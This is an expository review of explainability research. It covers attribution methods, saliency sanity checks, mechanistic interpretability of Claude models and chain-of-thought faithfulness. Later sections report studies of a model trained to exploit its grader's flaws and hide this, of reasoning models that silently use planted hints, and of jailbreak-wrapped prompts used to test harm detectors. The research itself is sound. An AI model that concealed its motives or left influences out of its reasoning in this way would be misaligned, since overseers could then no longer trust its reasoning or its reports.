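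The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, covering criminal records, credit, news articles and photographs. They compared the inputs that each pair of methods ranked highest. For the news classifier, most pairs put the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of the top places. The methods agreed more when there were fewer inputs to rank. When LIME and a version of SHAP scored patches of a photograph, their rankings had a correlation of about 0.9. But when Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

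The methods can disagree without any of them being faulty, because they measure different things, as Ben's three scores do. But a score can't be interpreted without its definition, and users seem to lack a way to choose between methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would decide between them, 86% of the answers amounted to either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing. A lender could also avoid an awkward explanation by trying several methods and keeping the most convenient result.

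### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem behind Ben's misleading zero extends beyond toy models. Its theorems concern attribution methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is *linear* if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would have got on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

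A user might try to infer from an input's attribution score whether raising that input slightly would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for making this inference can guarantee better results than random guessing, because the score depends partly on how the model treats distant cases. For any behaviour near the case being explained and any attribution score, one can construct a model that has both by changing how it treats distant cases until the averages used to compute the score give the desired value. Two models can therefore give an input the same score even though raising the input slightly raises the output in one and lowers it in the other.

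The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that the comparison group includes cases outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to contain the bent ones. This is true of moderately large neural networks but not of linear models, and these methods do work for linear models. Ben's inputs take only two values each, so his table illustrates the theorem but is not an instance of it.

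A method with no guarantee of being right can still be right about a particular trained model. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the inferences by changing the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple measures of local sensitivity sometimes did much better than that on tables of data, but no method did much better on images. The image test may be a little harsh, since the researchers tested single pixels and few people need to know whether one pixel matters. The result for tables is harder to dismiss because banks use that kind of data.

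They propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For instance, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a diagnosis. The test would detect an effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the model's output does not change too abruptly. This uses the earlier intervention check in place of an explanation. It seems the right default for anyone who can run the model and has a definite question. It is less helpful to someone who does not yet know what to ask, and the newsgroup example suggests that attributions are still useful for finding inputs worth testing.

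Scoring inputs in groups may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when inputs are correlated, separate scores fail even for some very simple functions, but scores for groups of inputs can succeed. In Ben's case, a single score for "high income together with a missed payment" would describe the refusal better than two separate ones.

### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

For images, developers usually display attributions as a *saliency map*, a copy of the picture in which the brightest pixels are supposed to have mattered most. The basic version uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the score for a label such as "bird" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to look noisy, so researchers have developed refinements. SmoothGrad adds a little random noise to many copies of the picture and averages their maps. Guided Backpropagation discards negative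 signals as it works backwards through the network, which produces crisp outlines.

A saliency map can show a crisp outline of a bird, and seem to explain the answer "bird", while depending very little on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output end. A map that explains what the model has learned should change drastically. The gradient map did, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed, even when every weight was random. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

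Some results were misleading in another way. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative scores was no longer related to the original. A person comparing the two maps by eye could easily have missed the change. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any trained model, produces very similar pictures.

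*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for a trained model differed clearly from those for a random one. Failing the test on one set of pictures therefore doesn't show that a method is unreliable on all pictures. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, since the gradient map passed but did no better than guessing in the image experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues. The test is still useful as a minimum requirement, and researchers continue to apply it to newer designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

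### Models built to hide their bias

The failures so far were unintentional, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could make its explanations mislead on purpose. LIME and SHAP both alter inputs at random, which produces combinations that no real person has. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these artificial records. It sent real records to a model that decided purely by race or gender, and artificial ones to a model that used an irrelevant variable.

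They tried this on data about criminal defendants, American communities and German loan applicants. LIME ranked the irrelevant variable first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. The disguise removed the sensitive variable from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, but in only about 70% when the decoy model used two irrelevant variables. The models built to fool SHAP also reproduced the biased decisions on only 75% to 91% of real files.

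This attack requires intent and some skill, so we can learn little from it about ordinary errors. It matters most to an auditor who can query a company's model but not inspect it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for the explanation methods, but the auditor may have a simpler option, which is to compare the model's decisions for real applicants of different races or genders. The disguised model still discriminates on real files, so this comparison would expose it, at least when the bias is as crude as in these experiments.

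### Attribution in language models

Researchers have adapted all these methods to language models. They can delete a word from a prompt, measure the gradient, fit a local formula or estimate Shapley values, and then highlight the words with the highest scores. Each token of the answer can have a score for every token of the prompt, so a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 200 would have 100,000 scores.

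Sun describes a more basic limit, which also undermined Ben's explanation. When a model checks a claim about someone called Rodney against evidence, it matters that "Rodney" appears in both, but separate scores for the two words do not show this. Methods that score pairs of tokens can, but a text of 1,000 tokens has almost 500,000 pairs. Even perfect scores would not show how the model got from the words to its output, which only an analysis of its internal components could reveal.

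Companies have also begun to use language models to turn attributions from other models into readable reports. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tested this on records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. A model predicted whether each person would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Kamalov hid the results of expensive tests, such as brain scans, had software fill the gaps in five different ways, and calculated Shapley values. Tests whose results were hidden received 12% to 23% of the total credit, and this share rose to 28% to 45% when four kinds of test were missing.

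Kamalov calls this "phantom attribution" and regards it as unfaithful, which seems slightly too strong. Alice's bank filled her blank with a zero, and a large negative score for "months at address" correctly shows that the zero influenced the result. It would be a mistake to read the score as evidence about Alice, but readers of a fluent report are likely to do so, and so were the language models that wrote Kamalov's 51,200 reports. The more credit the missing tests had received, the more often a report cited them as if somebody had carried them out.

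Without special instructions, freely downloadable language models mentioned a missing test only 48% of the time. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%. Their reports did worse on whether ordering a missing test would change the prediction, the question a doctor would care about most. Kamalov checked these statements by restoring the hidden results and found only 27% to 41% of them correct. Accuracy rose to 69% for the downloadable models and 99.9% for a commercial one when software reran the prediction model to check each statement and sent errors back for correction, an improvement that better prose alone had not achieved.

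### Models that need no separate explanation

Ben's bank does not need LIME or SHAP, because it could print the four numbers in the table. The table is the model, so it cannot misrepresent the model, and it shows the odd penalty for high earners that the Shapley value concealed. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that institutions should use models people can read directly, like this one, for all high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that if a simple explanation agreed with a complicated model in every case, nobody would need the complicated model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person affected cannot tell where. LIME's defenders can reply that an explanation of one case only needs to be right near that case, but Ben's example shows that it can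 be wrong even there.

Rudin considers the usual objection to simple models, that they are less accurate, largely a myth for tables of meaningful variables. In her best-known example, three rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted re-arrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use. Lundberg and Lee say that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Krishna and colleagues say much the same of deep neural networks, but neither paper sets out to test this.

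In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a model that adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus a few curves for pairs of variables. It predicted deaths from pneumonia about as well as far less readable methods. The curves showed that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. Asthmatic patients had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent them home instead. Doctors could see this error in the curve and remove it.

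Test scores can also exaggerate how much accuracy a simpler model loses. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the misleading words from the newsgroup data, accuracy on the held-back posts fell from 94.0% to 88.6%, but accuracy on the separate web pages rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. The original model had scored higher on the held-back posts partly because it relied on a flaw in the data.

These examples support Rudin's argument for credit, criminal justice and much of medicine, where a bank or hospital already records variables such as income and age. They do not show that a readable model is always as accurate as a more complicated one, so an institution would have to measure the difference on its own data. But because the alternatives are so unreliable, it seems fair to ask a lender to try a readable model first and to justify anything more complicated.

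Readable models have several limits. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that a formula with hundreds of variables is too much for a person to take in, even though it is open to inspection. A readable model can also discriminate in ways that reading it will not reveal. If postcode is closely related to ethnicity, a rule about postcodes may disadvantage a minority without mentioning ethnicity. Most importantly, readable models depend on inputs that mean something individually. A single pixel does not, and a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Some image classifiers are easier to follow because they compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but no readable set of rules comes close to a large language model at writing or answering questions in ordinary text.

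## How much of a large model's internal computation can be explained?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the concepts a model represents internally and trace how those concepts lead to an output. So far they have explained only parts of some computations, and most attempts to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached an answer did not produce a satisfying explanation.

### Why single neurons mix concepts

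A typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore cannot follow a computation just by watching which neurons become active, as they could if one neuron responded only to Texas and another only to rabbits. Some neurons in image models do seem to respond to a single concept. The leading explanation for the mixed responses in language models is *superposition*, in which a model needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

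An invented model with two neurons can represent three concepts in this way.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Texas** | 1 | 0 |
| **Rabbit** | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| **Addition** | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so a value of −0.5 could mean "rabbit" or "addition". The values of the two neurons together identify the concept, as long as only one is present. If all three are present at equal strength, their patterns cancel out and both neurons have a value of zero. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. This is usually true of text, since a sentence about Texas rarely also concerns rabbits and addition.

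### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A *sparse autoencoder* takes an activation and converts it into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The list is much longer than the activation, which leaves room for more concepts than neurons. In the simplest version, training minimises

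$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction, and $f_i$ is the nonnegative strength of feature $i$. Each feature's direction has length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$.

Suppose the two neurons have values 2 and 0. "Texas" at strength 2 reproduces these values exactly. So does "Texas" at strength 3 with "rabbit" and "addition" at strength 1 each, because the extra parts cancel out. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the simpler one. Training also favours a slight inaccuracy, because "Texas" at strength 1.95 gives a total of error and penalty of 0.1975, which is lower than the 0.2 for the exact reconstruction. Some later designs avoid this distortion by penalising the number of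 active features instead of their strength.

Neither term in the formula refers to meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the training would succeed equally well if no person could interpret any of the features. People have to name the features afterwards, usually by reading the texts in which a feature is most active and looking for what they share. It is easy to choose the wrong name. In *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at first thought a feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a 6 and a 9. They caught the mistake because they could check the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. A vaguer concept, such as a particular way of refusing a request, can't be checked this way because nobody can list every case of it.

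### How a transcoder stands in for part of a model

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the model but does not show how a layer turned one activation into the next. A typical feature combines very many neurons, each of which responds to its input in its own way. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) observed that tracing connections through all these neurons tends to produce unmanageably large diagrams, so they used *transcoders* instead. A transcoder receives the same input as one of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process information at each token's position) and learns to predict that layer's output using a small number of active features. Its loss has the same two parts as a sparse autoencoder's, but the first compares the prediction with the layer's output.

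Ameisen and colleagues use a *cross-layer* transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token on average. Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder and leaving the attention layers unchanged produces a substitute for the whole model, built partly from features people can often interpret.

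### How an attribution graph links features

To explain one answer, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the substitute to fit the prompt. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original layer's, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions, and hold them fixed. The adjusted substitute then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

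With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5. "Texas" then adds 2 to the input of "say Austin". If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.5 and nothing else is connected, the total input is 3.5. The "say Austin" feature becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

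An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows that run from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the parts that contribute least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

### The Dallas case: hypothesis and test

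Claude 3.5 Haiku could have named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by recalling a similar sentence it had memorised, or by first working out the state. In the attribution graph that Lindsey and colleagues produced, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", which skips the step of identifying the state.

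At this stage, the two-step path is a hypothesis, because the graph describes the substitute. To test it, researchers change the features' activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other states' capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
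| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers chose their labels and groups before they measured these effects, so they could not relabel a feature to fit the result. The swap is the most persuasive test, because the shortcut alone would not lead to Sacramento. But it does not show how much each route contributed to the original answer.

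The features they changed still belong to the transcoder, so the test isn't fully independent of the substitute. Their technique also guarantees some of the agreement between features in the early layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual answer, which the technique does not guarantee. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts this as the best available standard, on the grounds that a badly misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original model.

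Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same kind of change at other positions had no effect. They found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan ahead or because the transcoder lacks the relevant features.

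### How much the graphs cover

| Measure | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that gave satisfying insight | About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Substitute's most likely next token matches the original's | About half | An 18-layer research model |
| Error in reproducing the MLP layers' outputs | 11.5% | The 18-layer model |
| Error in reproducing the MLP layers' outputs | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
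| Time to understand one graph | Usually 1–2 hours, before testing | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The first figure is the researchers' own estimate, and "satisfying" has no fixed threshold. The second comes from the substitute without prompt-specific corrections. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the substitute might do better on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. The figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder has almost twice the error.

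Anthropic estimates that it takes a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words, although a trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes. At two hours each, a thousand prompts would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A few hours may be acceptable for investigating one serious failure, but the method is too slow to explain a chatbot's everyday answers.

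Smaller graphs are easier to read but leave out more. Ameisen and colleagues score a graph's completeness by how much of the input to its important nodes comes from features shown in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. One would expect this trade-off from Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compact descriptions, although the loss here is gradual.

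The graphs predict the effects of some interventions better than others. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature of each pair from the original model, and found a correlation of 0.72. When they made matching changes in the substitute model and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A broad claim such as "the model goes through Texas" therefore seems better supported than the detailed arrows in the graph.

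### Where the graphs fail

Because the graphs take attention patterns as given, they cannot explain an answer that depends mainly on attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature associated with the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which breaks down attention between two positions into contributions from pairs of features.

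Error nodes can also hide the important step. A user asked, in jumbled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost every node on the jumbled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

In other cases, the answer depends on a feature being inactive, and the graphs normally show only active ones. Features for "can't answer" are active by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and familiar names suppress them. The researchers found this by comparing the basketball player Michael Jordan with an invented person, "Michael Batkin". The graph for Michael Jordan alone would not show the features that his name had switched off.

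Features can also be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Larger transcoders, which capture more of the computation, split concepts into even narrower features. Researchers have since designed "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together. These substantially reduce a related fault, in which a general feature fails to activate on cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

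### When a simple probe does better

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a freely downloadable language model. The alternative was a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples, here about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts.

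They tested both methods on new datasets and on disguises absent from the training examples. Some harmful requests came wrapped in text meant to get round the model's safeguards. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for synonyms of its key words. The linear probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. No single autoencoder feature could properly separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts.

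The autoencoder had also lost relevant information, since a probe trained on its reconstructed activations did worse than one trained on the originals. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and made fundamental research on them a lower priority. Other groups had obtained similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve performance.

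Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse in this comparison. The experiment tests whether a classifier works better on new cases when it uses only a few understandable concepts, which could be false however well the autoencoder separates those concepts. Another participant added that the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one behind the researchers' labels, whereas a probe learns the researchers' concept directly. On this view, predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test.

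This reply seems right about the experiment's implications for explanation. A probe can establish that an activation contains information about harm, but not whether or how the model uses that information. The reply is less convincing as a defence of autoencoders as safety tools, because anyone monitoring for harmful requests needs a detector that works, and the probe performed better with fewer resources. A member of the DeepMind team also answered that this experiment was only one of several reasons for the change of priorities, which included other failed applications and known defects.

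### When readable features mean little

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the randomisation test for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, and an automated scoring method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Readable features therefore fail the test, as some saliency maps did.

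One explanation is that text itself has structure, and some of that structure remains after the text passes through a random network. A feature for a particular word could appear simply because the word occurs in the input. This undermines judging an autoencoder by how readable its features are. It weakens the Dallas result much less, because a random network would not answer "Austin" or switch to "Sacramento" after the right intervention.

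In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen themselves. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate, and researchers cannot run the same test on a real language model because nobody knows its true features, if it has any. Still, the low figure is a good reason not to treat an autoencoder's features as a complete list of a model's concepts.

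### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a correct set of features might not lead to a single explanation. For example, a network that should output yes when exactly one of two switches is on could test whether at least one is on and then exclude the case where both are. It could also test for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output yes if either is true. Both procedures give the same output in all four cases.

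In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation, which nobody could do for a large model. Several different *circuits*, meaning parts of a network that carry out a behaviour, could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed tests based on intervention. So a successful intervention can rule out some explanations without proving that only one remains.

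A related problem is that cross-layer transcoders can hide steps in the original model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues compared two substitute models on the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...". The one with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a long chain of Copenhagen features, in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" reinforced each other. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but if the original model does reinforce the concept layer by layer, the graph hides this. The sparsity penalty may even encourage this simplification, since one feature that writes to many layers can incur a smaller penalty than a separate feature in each.

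Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and allows people to change it. This works as long as rival explanations agree about the cases that matter. But they may disagree about unfamiliar prompts, which matter to a developer who wants to know whether a repair will hold on them.

### Judging methods by their usefulness

Smith and colleagues no longer assume that a model contains a true set of concepts for researchers to find. They propose judging a method by whether it helps with a task people already care about and how it compares with the best simple alternative. An imperfect method could still be valuable if it helped explain a mysterious failure.

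In the researchers' own project, the autoencoder had a feature for question marks that separated harmful from harmless training prompts surprisingly well. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected the data, which also improved the probe that outperformed the autoencoder. They acknowledge that simpler methods might have found the same fault.

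In a more ambitious case, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Features related to the flaws were active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the subject. One habit that resulted from the training was adding an unrequested rhyme about the task. Suppressing the features reduced the probability of this from about 48% to about 12%. This is evidence that the method can expose a motive that the model does not reveal. But the researchers already knew the motive, which made it much easier to find than an unknown one would be.

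Marks sees the greatest potential for understanding a model's features where suitable labelled examples are unavailable. It may be hard to collect data that distinguishes a model that outputs what it represents as true from one that outputs what its user believes. A probe would need such data, but a researcher who understood the relevant features might not. Marks tried this approach on a program that predicted people's occupations from short biographies and relied partly on gender. Removing gender-related features helped, but deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

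Usefulness seems the right standard for deciding which methods to fund or adopt, but it cannot replace faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, an explanation can improve people's decisions while misrepresenting the model. A researcher who claims that a model used "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching an answer still needs to test that claim by intervening on the model.

### What has been shown on large models

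The evidence for individual mechanisms extends to widely used commercial models. The rhyming, addition and Dallas results come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, though the smallest in its family. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) extended this work to Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model. Its main tool translates activations into text, and it used attribution graphs as an independent check. In one case, the model ignored a rigged tool's result and repeated an earlier answer, and the graphs supported the interpretation that it was drawing on that earlier answer.

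Some of the more systematic results come from smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often a substitute matches its original on an 18-layer research model, Smith and colleagues compared autoencoders with probes on Gemma 2 9B, and the complete lists of rival circuits exist only for tiny networks. In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models with most of their weights set to zero. The resulting circuits were much smaller and easier to understand, but the researchers had not found a way to keep this advantage in large models.

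Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. But they can use the same method to produce attribution graphs of popular downloadable models, with free software that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have also replicated and extended the work in a joint report published on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features.

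Results on larger models can be mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same couplet about the carrot and found signs that it, too, planned to end on "rabbit". They then changed its activation at the line break to represent a mouse instead. This worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines, including one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". They suggest they may have changed the wrong layer, the plan may be spread over several tokens, or their tool may have rebuilt the activation imperfectly.

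## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before their final answer. Anyone can read this text, whereas a researcher needs an hour or two to understand one attribution graph. The text usually contains the steps that led to the answer when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing. On easy tasks, it can leave out the one fact that decided the answer, and a reader may have no way of noticing.

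### Why writing first makes a difference

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 after it had already answered 95, so the description could not have affected the sum. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, because a language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, including those it has just written. If the model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, its attention layers can retrieve the 1 for use in the next step, much as a person uses scratch paper.

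Writing out intermediate steps helps a model because it has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can take to produce one token. Once it has written down an intermediate result, it can start the next step from there. *Reasoning models*, such as GPT-5 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, have had extra training in writing a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that this training in effect searches for the text that best helps a model reach a highly rewarded answer. That is a reason to expect the text to contain useful working, but not a reason to expect it to list everything that influenced the answer.

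The model also runs all its layers for every token, and that unwritten computation may determine the answer before the written reasoning reaches it. Researchers often overlook this. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

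### Cutting and altering the reasoning

If a model uses its written reasoning to reach its answer, changing that reasoning should change the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, 24% of those owners had at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population with at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and chose that option. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, 4.67%, which shows that on this question it was using what it had written.

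How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning varies with the type of question. Researchers cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. Having the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model already got 82% to 96% of those science questions right without written reasoning, compared with 28% of the algebra problems, so it may not have needed the text.

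Two further tests checked whether the written reasoning helped in hidden ways. Replacing it with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which suggests that the model relied on the content rather than on a code hidden in the phrasing.

Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning with no effect on the answer may still correctly describe how the model reached it, though there is no strong reason to expect it to. They also found that larger models depended less on their reasoning in most tasks. The experiment is now dated, because its chains of thought averaged four sentences and came from a model with no special training in reasoning. But its main result, that the same model's answers depend on its written reasoning in some tasks and not in others, has held up well.

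### Planted hints

A second kind of test checks whether the reasoning mentions something that demonstrably changed the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues put biasing patterns into prompts, such as worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The patterns shifted the models' answers to new questions, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay otherwise critical of this literature, accepts that the experiment refutes the simplest picture, in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

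Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's opinion, a data field containing the answer, or part of the program that would supposedly grade the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

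Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 freely downloadable reasoning models, using 498 questions. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for consistency hints, in which the prompt attributes an earlier answer to the model itself.

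These percentages are less exact than they look. They depend on how researchers judge whether a passage "acknowledges" a hint, and Young found that three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The hint also may not have caused the change in answer. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard science questions with no hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the correct answer, some of those switches would have looked like undisclosed use of it. Chen and colleagues corrected for random guessing, but METR points out that a model that has ruled out one or two options guesses better than chance.

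Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the basic result that models from many developers change their answers because of a hint and then write reasoning that never mentions it. How often they do this depends heavily on the model, the hint and the judge, so no single percentage describes chain-of-thought faithfulness.

### Is leaving something out the same as being unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that written reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They also show that a hint can influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions it.

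Their method is to mix and match. They take the reasoning a model wrote after seeing a hint, attach it to the original question without the hint, and measure how likely the model now is to choose the hinted answer. In symbols, the indirect effect is the average of

$$p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

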